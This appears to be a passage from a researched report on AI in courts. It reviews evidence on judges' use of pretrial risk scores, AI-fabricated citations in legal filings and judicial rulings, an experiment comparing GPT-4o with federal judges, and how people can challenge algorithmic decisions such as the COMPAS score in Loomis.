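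Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. Commissioners' decisions matched the tool's recommendation in 75.5% of cases when they saw it and 69.9% when they didn't, so seeing it raised agreement by about six percentage points. A court that reported only the 75.5% would greatly overstate the tool's influence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put the rate at which judges followed the recommendations at 70%, which matches the rate for commissioners who didn't see them.

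The decisions changed but didn't measurably improve. Commissioners with the PSA were about as likely as those without it to release someone who then missed court or was arrested, and about as likely to set bail for someone who would have attended court and avoided arrest if released without bail. None of the differences was statistically significant, overall or within groups defined by race or sex.

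*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) gives the final results, which were similar. Among people whose score for new crime was 5 out of 6, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner had the PSA and 58% when the commissioner didn't. Yet police arrested 28% of defendants for a new crime in cases with the PSA and 27% in cases without it. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not change significantly either.

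Griffin and colleagues offer two likely reasons, though they are certain of neither. One is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. The other is that bail itself had little effect, since they estimate that a commissioner's choice of bail would change the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. If that is right, even a perfect prediction would have had little effect on crime or court attendance.

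The trial's design may also have hidden some of the PSA's effect, because the same commissioners handled cases with and without it. A commissioner who learned from the scores to worry more about missed court dates might have done so in every case, which would shrink the measured difference. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data in simulations and finds that a trial's design and judges' biases can alter the measured effect.

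*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 first arrests from a larger trial in four Utah counties. Judges there made the first bail decision from a paper file, with no hearing and no lawyers. The judges were much harsher than the recommendations, whereas the Dane County commissioners had been more lenient than theirs. The Utah judges set cash bail against a recommendation of release in 52.7% of all cases without the PSA and 46.1% with it.

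| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| First arrests analysed | 1,891 | 9,855 |
| Harsher on the whole | The recommendations | The judges |
| Agreement without the PSA | 69.9% | 42.3% |
| Agreement with the PSA | 75.5% | 48.3% |

Agreement rose by about six percentage points in both places, although this meant more bail in one and less in the other. This is fairly good evidence that judges pay some attention to a score but still mostly decide as they would have without one.

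Whether the PSA improved Utah judges' decisions depends on how much weight one gives to different harms. Imai and colleagues calculated the value of the decisions under many sets of weights. The more harmful they took cash bail to be in itself, the more often decisions made with the PSA had a higher value than those made without it. Under other weights, the results were inconclusive. They also argue that a risk score measures the wrong thing, because it estimates what someone will do if released without bail, and a judge needs to know whether bail would make a difference. Two defendants might have the same score because each has a 40% chance of missing court. Bail would help with a defendant who would turn up if his own money were at stake, but not with one who is homeless, loses track of dates and would miss court regardless.

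### Which judges' overrides help

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that replacing the commissioners' decisions in Dane County with the PSA's recommendations would have led to more unnecessary bail, especially for non-white defendants. They gave the same nine factors and related details to Llama 3, now an old language model, and it was also too harsh. By this measure, the commissioners did better than both the PSA and Llama 3.

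Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a large mid-Atlantic city. They compared each judge with the local algorithm at the same release rate, so that lenient judges wouldn't look worse just for releasing more people. If a judge released 80 people out of 100, they estimated how the 80 with the lowest risk scores would have behaved. Some of those 80 might have been detained, so their behavior on release had to be inferred. Because cases reached judges more or less at random, the people a strict judge detained resembled some of those a lenient judge released, and the study used the lenient judge's records to estimate what the detained people would have done.

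Of the 62 judges in the sample, 90% did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The other 10%, about six judges, beat the algorithm. On average, human discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

Those six or so judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they differed in their use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, whereas the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also made too much of an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated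 cases. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's terms, the best judges added *U* and most of the others added ε. Because the two groups had similar override rates, a court can't judge the quality of its human oversight by counting overrides.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Angelova and colleagues compared how well judges and an algorithm ranked defendants, holding the release rate fixed. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the actual recommendations, which also reflected a local decision about how much risk to tolerate. Those recommendations called for bail in about 36% of cases, although only 5% of defendants were later arrested for a violent crime. As predictions of violence, most of them were bound to be false alarms, however well the scores ranked people. A county could have reduced the false alarms by changing the table that converts scores into recommendations. The tools and judges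 also differed between the studies, so neither result reliably predicts what would happen in another city.

Research on New York City supports the view that many judges predict risk poorly. In a 2018 simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, a machine-learning model could have cut pretrial crime, mostly missed court dates, by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. Judges had released people with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as people with a risk of 48%. They tended to go by the current charge, so they released high-risk people accused of minor offenses. To achieve the simulated gains, judges would have to follow the model every time, which they haven't done with any real tool.

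Studies of real tools suggest that judges often achieve little by detaining defendants whom the tool recommends releasing. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) found that 15% of judges followed recommendations to release less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. The judges who followed them most released over three times as many defendants as those who followed them least and had smaller racial disparities in detention, yet the defendants assigned to them reoffended at the same rate. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that reforms that included the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) also led to more releases in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, without more missed court dates or new charges. But the county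 changed other policies at the same time and had used a different tool before, so the PSA may not have caused these results.

Virginia's sentencing tool recommended alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders. In a 2024 study summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges often departed from these recommendations. Judges were more lenient than recommended towards people with certain ages, jobs or family situations, and harsher towards black defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that if judges had always followed the tool, fewer people would have gone to prison and slightly more would have reoffended. This estimate is less certain than the finding about how judges behaved, because it assumes that prisoners would have reoffended at similar rates to released people with the same score.

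### The evidence on automation bias

Most of the evidence on judges suggests that they trust risk scores too little, although much of the law on human oversight rests on the assumption that people will trust machines too much. In Utah, judges who had the PSA set bail against its advice in nearly half of all cases. In Dane County, commissioners rejected 48% of the recommendations for bail they saw. The Virginia tool's influence fell over time. In Pennsylvania, judges largely did not use a sentencing tool. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) attributes this to local customs about pre-sentence reports, poor communication with judges, and changes that the state's sentencing commission made to the tool in response to years of objections from the public and from insiders.

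Laboratory experiments, mostly with members of the public, also show modest effects. Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues reported in 2019 that participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. That same year, Ben Green and Yiling Chen found that people who saw a risk score predicted better than people who didn't, but worse than the score alone. The score also affected predictions about high-risk defendants differently depending on whether the defendant was black or white. Both studies are described in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review, which concludes that the research shows no sign of over-reliance.

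The frequent overrides show that judges are willing to disagree with a tool, but are weak evidence that they notice its errors. A judge can reject a third of all recommendations and still accept the mistaken ones. Ben-Michael and colleagues checked whether commissioners who saw the PSA became better at rejecting its mistaken recommendations, and found no clear improvement.

To test that properly, researchers need cases in which they know the machine is wrong. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two such experiments, in which people read testimony and gave a verdict. When the AI's assessment was wrong, people who gave their own verdict before seeing it stayed closer to the testimony than those who saw the assessment first. When the AI was right, seeing its assessment first seemed to help in the smaller experiment but made no significant difference in the larger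 one. Asking people to decide first therefore reduced the harm from bad advice while losing little, if any, of the benefit of good advice. A court could adopt this rule at little expense, but pretrial hearings in large American cities last only two to five minutes, according to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), which may leave judges little time to follow it.

Kentucky provides the best evidence that a recommendation can sway judges. Megan Stevenson (2018) studied the state's 2011 bail reform as a whole, and Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, isolated one part of it. Judges already had risk levels for defendants. From June 2011, the state also recommended that they not require money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. Cases just above the line between moderate and high risk got no such recommendation, so Albright could compare how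 decisions changed on each side of the line. The recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases.

Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people facing minor charges who had no risk factors, although judges learn almost nothing new about them from a risk level. So judges hadn't necessarily come to trust the prediction more. Albright suggests that the recommendation protected judges from blame, because a judge who followed official advice can share responsibility with whoever designed it if a released defendant commits a crime. This differs from automation bias, and training judges to doubt the machine wouldn't address it. The protection might even be welcome where judges detain harmless people for fear of headlines. But it would also apply to a judge who followed a recommendation to detain, and nobody would discover if that decision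 was a mistake.

### Whether feedback improves judgement

People usually get better at predicting when they learn whether their earlier predictions were right. In a 2018 experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, members of the public predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, but the researchers told them after each answer whether they were right. People did considerably worse in later studies without that feedback, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the feedback probably explains the difference. These were separate experiments, so other differences between them may have contributed.

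Judges work in much worse conditions for learning. A defendant's trial may be months away, and another judge may handle it. No one can know how a detained person would have behaved if released. Judges mostly hear about releases that went badly, so they learn to be cautious whether or not caution is warranted.

Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang have designed trials to test whether better feedback would help. They planned to give Texas judges private feedback and a public report card on their bail decisions (Dobbie and Yang, 2021, *Reducing Racial Disparities in Bail Decisions*). About 50 judges in four counties were to take part. Judges in the treatment group would get an email every month or two, and the team would record whether they opened the links, according to the William T. Grant Foundation's *Reducing Racial Disparities in Bail Decisions*. A larger trial would divide about 180 judges into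 two equal groups and show one group their own results, with updates about every six months (Dobbie and Yang, 2022, *Providing Feedback to Judges in Texas and New York*). The team planned to run it from March 2023 to March 2025. The registry entry, last updated in May 2023, lists it as still in development and gives no results.

The planned feedback includes each judge's release rate and "good conduct rate", the share of released defendants who come to court and aren't arrested again within three months. A judge can raise the good conduct rate by releasing fewer people. In the invented court, 570 of the 660 people released behaved well, or 86%. If the judge had also detained the 60 people released against the tool's advice, the rate would have risen to 88%, but 42 more harmless people would be in jail. Showing both rates together makes it easier to spot when a judge's good conduct rate rises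 this way. Showing judges how colleagues with similar caseloads did would help more, because a judge who detains twice as many people as a colleague and gets the same results has good reason to reconsider.

A court could give magistrates feedback that doesn't depend on outcomes by showing them similar cases that their colleagues decided differently, with the kind of matching that Manchanda and colleagues used in Harris County. This avoids the selective labels problem because the court knows every decision, including decisions to detain, but it wouldn't show who was right.

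The people who choose a tool also need feedback, and it can arrive late. Dane County began supplying the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody in January 2020, as soon as the random assignment ended, according to *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019). The researchers still had to follow defendants for two years and analyse the data. The Dane County Community Justice Council heard the final results in January 2024, four years after the PSA had become routine. Its *2024 Year in Review* reports on the study and still describes the scores as something commissioners may use.

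## Checking text written by AI in filings and rulings

A judge who sees a risk score has one number to accept or reject, but a legal brief contains hundreds of statements, any of which could be wrong. Suppose a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, writes a brief of 200 sentences and gets each one right 99% of the time, with its errors scattered at random. The chance that the whole brief is correct is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. A reader can't pick out the wrong sentences by their style, because they read as fluently as the correct ones.

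A lawyer can look up most of these statements, but that is extra work. A lawyer who finds a case by reading it already knows that it exists and roughly what it decided, while one who gets the citation from an AI draft still has to check both. If a draft cites 25 cases, and each takes one minute to look up and 15 minutes to read, confirming that they exist takes 25 minutes, and skipping the reading saves more than six hours.

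When the people filing AI-written text don't check it, somebody else has to. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that Lee Dunst, a magistrate judge in New York, found that five cases cited in a motion didn't exist. Dunst wrote that the court then had to research earlier rulings on lawyers' misuse of AI when it should have been settling a routine point of procedure. Length adds to the burden. According to *Поліцейський з Англії попросив ШІ написати показання так, щоб суддя заплакав* (Закон і Бізнес, 2026), Brett Dixon, president of the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, complained of receiving 60 rambling pages from a commercial AI tool instead of three from a lawyer who had thought about the problem.

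### Four checks on a citation

Suppose a tenant's brief argues that landlords must give written notice before they enter a home, and supports this with a quotation from a hypothetical case called *Harmon v. Doyle*. A proper check has four steps:

1. Look up the case to see whether it exists.
2. Find the quotation in the judgment, and make sure that the court was speaking for itself and not repeating one side's argument.
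3. Read enough of the judgment to see whether it supports the point. If *Harmon* was about shops, it may not help someone renting a flat.
4. Find out whether the case is still good law, using a citator, a database that records how later courts have treated each decision. A higher court may have overturned *Harmon* last year.

Software is good at checking whether a cited case exists. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a free service from the American non-profit Free Law Project that compares citations with more than 18 million real ones. The service can't tell whether a case supports the point it is cited for, which Hicks says still takes "a careful read". Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that a real case cited for the wrong point also passes a citator search, and may survive a quick skim if it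 comes from a related area of law.

These less obvious errors seem to be a growing share of the problem. Calvert's *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, as saying in February 2026 that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or misstatements of the law. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in his filing didn't exist. His correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally.

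Specialist research tools reduce the risk of invented cases by retrieving real documents before they answer. Varun Magesh and colleagues found in a 2025 article, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), that these tools still gave false answers 17% to 33% of the time. The tools they tested are now old, so current ones probably do better.

A brief can contain mistakes even if every citation in it passes all four checks. Hicks reports on tests by the legal AI company Harvey, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that their client didn't need to give up, or dropped good arguments from earlier filings. Only someone who knows the client and the case is likely to notice these mistakes.

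Witness statements are harder still to check, because a reader can't tell whose words they are. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) recounts a serious assault case in which a police officer gave an interview transcript to Microsoft's Copilot and asked for a victim's statement that would secure the highest sentence and make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. Only the officer's prompt, not the statement, showed what had happened. In another case, an insolvency judge read a junior solicitor's chat history to trace the source of a quotation from a non-existent statute. Courts that want to investigate such text will often need the prompts. The Civil Justice Council has also recommended that witnesses in civil cases declare that AI didn't shape their evidence.

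### From Mata v. Avianca to Ayinde v Haringey

The first widely known case of fabricated citations began with a passenger who sued the airline Avianca over an injury. His lawyers used ChatGPT to oppose the airline's request to dismiss the claim, and cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court challenged the citations, his lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them, and to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Charlotin notes in *AI Hallucination Cases*, his database of rulings in such cases, that Castel punished the lawyers because they had not only failed to check the cases but also "doubled down" when they should have corrected the record.

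Castel didn't need a new rule to do this. A lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court already vouches that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the claims. Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", and according to Hicks, appeals courts have started quoting that line to lawyers. Other courts therefore learned of the problem through precedent, well before rule-makers acted. Some rule-makers have since responded. UNC Law Library mentions a 2026 change to one state's court rules that requires filings to include verification that the authorities cited "exist and are accurately cited". The requirement clearly covers a case that doesn't exist, but whether it covers a real case that doesn't support the point depends on how courts read "accurately".

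In June 2025 two senior High Court judges in England ruled on two cases, *Ayinde v Haringey* and *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*. In *Ayinde*, a barrister acting for a man who wanted emergency housing from a London council had cited five cases that didn't exist. In *Al-Haroun*, a claim for £89 million, 18 of the 45 cases cited didn't exist. The client had done the research himself with the help of AI, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. The court referred the barrister and the solicitors in both cases to their regulators. It found that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings but decided not to start them, partly because she was very junior and there were open questions about who had trained and supervised her.

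The judges also said that guidance alone was not enough. They expected heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps, and warned that courts would ask in future cases whether they had. This partly answers Green's objection that human oversight shifts blame to the most junior person involved, because after *Ayinde* a managing partner who bought an AI tool and never set up a system for checking its work might have to explain why.

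American courts have also put pressure on the opposing side to catch fabricated citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated quotations but refused to award fees to the opponents, whose lawyers hadn't alerted the court to the fakes. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* cites the case and calls checking an opponent's citations both a strategic necessity and a professional obligation. Opponents are well placed to find errors because they know the area of law and want to win. But clients who have done nothing wrong must pay for the checking, and people without a lawyer may not be able to do it.

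### What the count of cases can show

Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started his database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations (a model's fabrications) were a problem in court. It had 149 cases that June and 690 by mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives a total of 2,334 in late November 2026. But the quarterly figures for 2026 fell from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter.

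Some of that fall may disappear as more cases are added. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, but the database has grown by 1,644 since mid-December 2025. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, as they seem to, about 250 of the cases added since then date from 2025 or earlier. These late additions have increased the count for those years by more than a third. A similar increase in the figure for the third quarter of 2026 would take it above the current figure for the first. The fall in the fourth quarter looks more likely to remain. At its current pace, the quarter would end with about 200 cases, and late additions would have to almost double that figure to match the third quarter's.

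The count also depends on what courts write down. Charlotin includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, apart from a few judicial decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The database therefore misses fakes that nobody notices, that lawyers quietly withdraw, or that judges ignore without comment. The survey of judges in South Korea found that fabricated citations were common, which suggests that many incidents never reach a written decision. Comparing countries is also risky. Vaquill, a software vendor, found that 1,492 of the 2,184 cases in the database in October 2026 came from the United States, but Charlotin says his coverage is strongest there because court records are easier to get.

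Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares an earlier version of the count with the roughly 40 million American cases filed since the start of 2023, and gets one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases. Clio, which sells software to lawyers, accepts that the true rate is almost certainly higher because the count misses fakes that nobody caught. The comparison is also weak because many of those 40 million cases must have ended without anyone filing a legal argument. A better denominator would be the number of filings drafted with AI that cite cases, but nobody knows that number.

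Charlotin himself concludes that there aren't that many cases, "all things considered". He may be right about the scale, but a rare error can still be serious for the opposing party.

Sanctions probably contributed little to the recent fall. Cases multiplied for more than two years after *Mata*, even as courts punished more lawyers. Penalties have also become heavier. In September 2026 a federal judge removed a California lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better models and tools. But lawyers' use of AI roughly doubled in a year, and cases might have risen faster without sanctions.

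Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves could show whether sanctions work. Both groups benefit from better models, but only lawyers can lose their licence, so effective sanctions should make fabricated citations fall faster among lawyers. Hicks reports that more than 800 of the cases in the database involve licensed lawyers and that most of the rest involve people without a licence, so there is enough data to try this. The result would still need careful interpretation, because judges who take the problem more seriously probably also write more decisions about it, which raises the count.

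Counts of British cases depend heavily on definitions. The barrister Matthew Lee knew of two or three in February 2025, and his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100. On his provisional classification, 64% concern people representing themselves and 18% concern lawyers. The list includes suspected and disputed incidents, and Lee warns that an entry doesn't prove anyone used AI. Bot Mutiny reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published 2026 judgments from England and Wales alone and found at least 25 cases with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. Lee writes that he wrongly expected better technology to have solved the problem by now. But his total is cumulative, so it doesn't contradict the recent fall that Charlotin describes.

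People also now come across AI text without looking for it. In November 2026 two High Court judges in England called a senior Crown prosecutor's explanation for citing an imaginary case "unsatisfactory". The citation apparently came from an AI answer that appeared during an ordinary internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). A year earlier, Stanford's Center for Internet and Society had found no American prosecutors in Charlotin's database. A rule that applies only to people who decide to use AI could miss mistakes like the Crown prosecutor's, but a duty to read every case one cites would cover them.

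No official body in the United States keeps a full record of these incidents. In a letter to the Senate, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) acknowledged that it didn't systematically track cases in which judges acted over AI-related filings. It collected data on sanctions against lawyers only in bankruptcy cases. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has cited the database kept by Charlotin, a researcher in Paris.

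### When the errors were the court's own

On 30 June 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a lawsuit by investors in the drug company CorMedix. Three weeks later the company's lawyer sent him a list of errors in the opinion. It quoted passages that weren't in the cited decisions, attributed statements to the defendants that they denied making, and got the outcomes of several cases backwards. Neals withdrew the opinion the next day.

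On 20 July Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. His order misquoted the law, named parties who weren't in the case and referred to four people who appeared nowhere in it. After the state's lawyers objected, he replaced the order, removed the original from the public record and described the mistakes as "clerical", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*.

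Nobody could make these two judges explain themselves the way lawyers who invent cases have to explain themselves to a judge. In Law360's *Fed. Judges Unlikely To Face Discipline For Possible AI Use*, the law professor Christina Frohock says "we may never know what happened". The judges did explain, because Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the committee that oversees the federal courts, wrote to them both on 6 October to ask whether their staff had used AI.

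A law student interning for Judge Neals had used ChatGPT for research without permission and against his chambers' policy. Wingate (2025) said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help write an early draft, which then went onto the docket without the usual reviews. He attributed the errors to "a lapse in human oversight". Neals's chambers already had a policy against this use of AI, and Wingate's had several levels of review, including a citation-checking tool, but these safeguards did not stop an unreviewed draft from being issued as a ruling.

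Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently, and staff must attach a printed copy of each cited case. Neals put in writing a ban on using AI to draft opinions and added more levels of review, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Wingate's printouts seem the most reliable of these measures, because staff can't print a non-existent case from a legal database and the judge can see at once if a printout is missing. A ban works only if people obey it, and Neals's intern had already ignored one. A printout shows only that the case exists, so somebody still has to read it.

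Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that Neals issued a corrected opinion in late August and again refused to dismiss the lawsuit. As in the South African school case, a fresh look at the law led to the same result. That is somewhat reassuring to the parties, but a judge who has already ruled publicly for one side may find it hard to reconsider the case with an open mind.

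In response to Grassley's questions, the Administrative Office also described interim guidance that the public hadn't seen. The federal judiciary's AI task force wrote the guidance, and the Office sent it to all federal judges and their staff on 31 July 2025. It cautions them against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. It recommends independently verifying all AI output and taking extreme care with novel legal questions. It also reminds them that they remain accountable for the work, and suggests that they consider whether to disclose their use of AI.

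The guidance went out eight days after Neals and Wingate withdrew their rulings, but the task force was already at work, and the letters don't show that the two errors prompted the guidance. The judiciary still hadn't published it in September 2026, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report. Litigants can therefore read only a summary of what judges should do.

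These two errors drew more of a response than most. The parties' lawyers recorded them, the press and a senator pursued them, and both judges changed how their chambers work. But the feedback loop is still missing its last step, because the Administrative Office's letter describes no way to find out whether judges verify what AI writes for them.

### A model that followed the law more closely than judges

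A ruling can have perfect citations and still be influenced by something legally irrelevant. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, tested for this by giving GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a case that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn. The case was an appeal by a military commander convicted of aiding war crimes. The experiment varied whether precedent favoured upholding or reversing the conviction, and whether the defendant had expressed regret and worked for reconciliation or had ridiculed the tribunal. Only the precedent was supposed to affect the decision.

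Posner and Saran ran the model 25 times on each of the four versions. They also compared it with 91 law students who had done the same experiment. The groups differed most when the precedent supported the conviction but the defendant was sympathetic:

| Share upholding the conviction when precedent supported it | GPT-4o | Law students | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic defendant | 100% | 91% | 40% |
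| Unsympathetic defendant | 96% | 92% | 100% |

Across all four versions, the defendant's attitude had a statistically significant effect on the judges, but the precedent did not. The reverse was true for GPT-4o. Three of the 31 judges also seem to have recorded the opposite decision from the one their reasons supported. GPT-4o never made this mistake, but the judges had only an hour.

Posner and Saran don't conclude that GPT-4o was the better judge because, they argue, it decided like the students, and hardly anyone thinks students would make better judges than professionals. They also suggest that experienced judges may know when following a rule would produce a bad result. The comparison with students is weaker than it looks, because students could be better than judges at ignoring a defendant's manner and still be worse at nearly everything else a judge does. But the experiment can't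 show who decided better, because people disagree about whether judges should ever depart from precedent for reasons of fairness.

The results also come from a single case, with only about eight judges for each version. GPT-4o couldn't process the longest documents, so it worked from summaries, which may have left out details that would have influenced a reader. Posner and Saran repeated the test on newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and 12 of 14 runs were still closer to the students than to the judges. However, the defendant's attitude influenced several of the newer models, and in one run Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher on the sympathetic defendant. A court that tests one model can't assume the next version will decide the same way.

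The written reasons may be the most troubling part for anyone reviewing a draft ruling, because none of the judges mentioned sympathy, although it seems to have affected them. When Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to assess the case as a legal scholar instead of as a judge, it became more likely to approve the sympathetic defendant's conviction, and its reasons didn't mention sympathy either. A reviewer could read such a draft carefully, check every citation and find nothing wrong. Posner and Saran detected the effect only by changing one fact and running the case again. A court could test a drafting tool the same way, for example by changing a party's nationality and comparing the drafts.

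A randomised trial of everyday legal work had more encouraging results. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues randomly assigned law students to do legal tasks with o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, with Vincent AI, a research tool that retrieves real legal sources, or with no AI. Both tools made the students much faster and improved the quality of much of their work. Students with o1-preview produced more fabrications than students without AI, while those with Vincent AI produced about as many. The error rates of 17% to 33% for research tools measure output before anyone edits it, so they are consistent with this result. The participants were students, though, so the trial can't show how well practising lawyers or judges catch a tool's mistakes.

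If retrieval and lookup tools remove most invented cases, reviewers can spend more time on what those tools miss, such as whether a case supports the point or what the draft has left out. Lawyers have traditionally learned to make these checks by reading a great many cases. According to Закон і Бізнес, Lord Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, warns that the greater danger is people gradually losing the ability to notice a machine's mistakes. A firm that lets its trainees rely on AI summaries may save money for years before it discovers that nobody there can spot errors in them.

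## How a person can challenge a decision made with AI

Contestation is a challenge to an AI-assisted decision by the person it affects. Judges and lawyers who check AI output mostly work from a file, which the affected person may know is wrong. For example, a defendant whose record shows three missed court dates knows that he was in hospital on one of them. An official who oversees an AI system checks it as part of the job and decides what to look at. A challenger starts from the harm the decision caused, often knows which fact is wrong, and has a strong reason to persist. But most challengers see only their own case and must persuade someone else to change the result.

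### What a challenge needs

Suppose a housing office uses a program to calculate benefits, and the program cuts a woman's payment because it counts the wages of her adult son, who moved out last year. To put this right she needs five things, in order:

1. Notice that a program helped to make the decision. Otherwise she may assume that a clerk looked into her circumstances.
2. An explanation that she can answer. "Household income too high" gives her nothing to dispute, but "your son is registered at your address" does.
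3. Access to enough of the system to test it. The program may make the same mistake about everyone whose registration is out of date, and her own letter won't show that.
4. A person with the power to change the result.
5. A remedy, such as repayment and a corrected record, so that the program doesn't cut her payment again next month.

Many people never reach the first step in challenging a decision. Katyal (2026) warns in *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* that biased systems can govern people without their realising it.

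The third is the most disputed because developers often treat their systems as trade secrets. *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, a Communications of the ACM opinion column by computer scientists, argues that defendants need to know what data a system used, where the data came from and how the system reached its recommendation. The column calls for a clear description of how the system works and independent tests of whether it performs as its developers claim. It considers publishing the source code neither necessary nor sufficient.

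Sometimes a challenger can test the output without seeing the system. *The Use of Data from Information Systems in Court Proceedings* (Bankova and Dimitrov, 2026) describes an example from Bulgaria. If an accused person disputes the transcript of a secretly recorded conversation, the court must obtain the original recording and let the parties listen to it. If the recording and transcript differ, the court appoints an expert. A prediction or a benefit calculation cannot be checked against a recording, so the challenger has to know how the system works.

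Katyal describes a successful challenge in West Virginia. A 27-year-old woman with severe developmental disabilities saw her funds from Medicaid, a public health insurance programme, fall from $130,000 to $72,000 after a contractor started using a secret algorithm. She could no longer stay in her family home. A federal court agreed that this violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure, because the contractor hadn't disclosed which factors the algorithm used or given reasons specific to her.

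### A secret score in Wisconsin

Eric Loomis had less success at the Supreme Court of Wisconsin in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). He had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His COMPAS scores showed high risk on all three scales. The sentencing judge ruled out probation, citing the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

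Loomis knew about the scores, and a court could change his sentence, but he couldn't find out how COMPAS weighed the facts about him because its developer, Northpointe, kept that secret. The justices held that judges may still consider the scores within certain limits. They reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report, including the count of 12 earlier arrests, and argue that other information showed the scores were wrong.

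That protects a defendant against a wrong input but not against a wrong weight. If Loomis had really had nine arrests, he could have said so. He couldn't show that the formula gave arrests too much weight, because only the company knew how much weight they had. The secrecy also hurt his argument about gender. The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used gender, and the justices held that Loomis hadn't proved that the judge relied on it in sentencing him. They also thought that using gender made the scores more accurate.

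Under the ruling, a judge may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether supervision in the community would be safe. The judge must give reasons for the sentence other than the scores. Any report containing the scores must warn the judge that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, that some studies have raised concerns about bias against minorities, that nobody has validated the tool for Wisconsin, and that its makers didn't design it for sentencing. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor quoted by ProPublica, praised the ruling's sophistication but pointed out that a high score will in practice make a minimum sentence much less likely.

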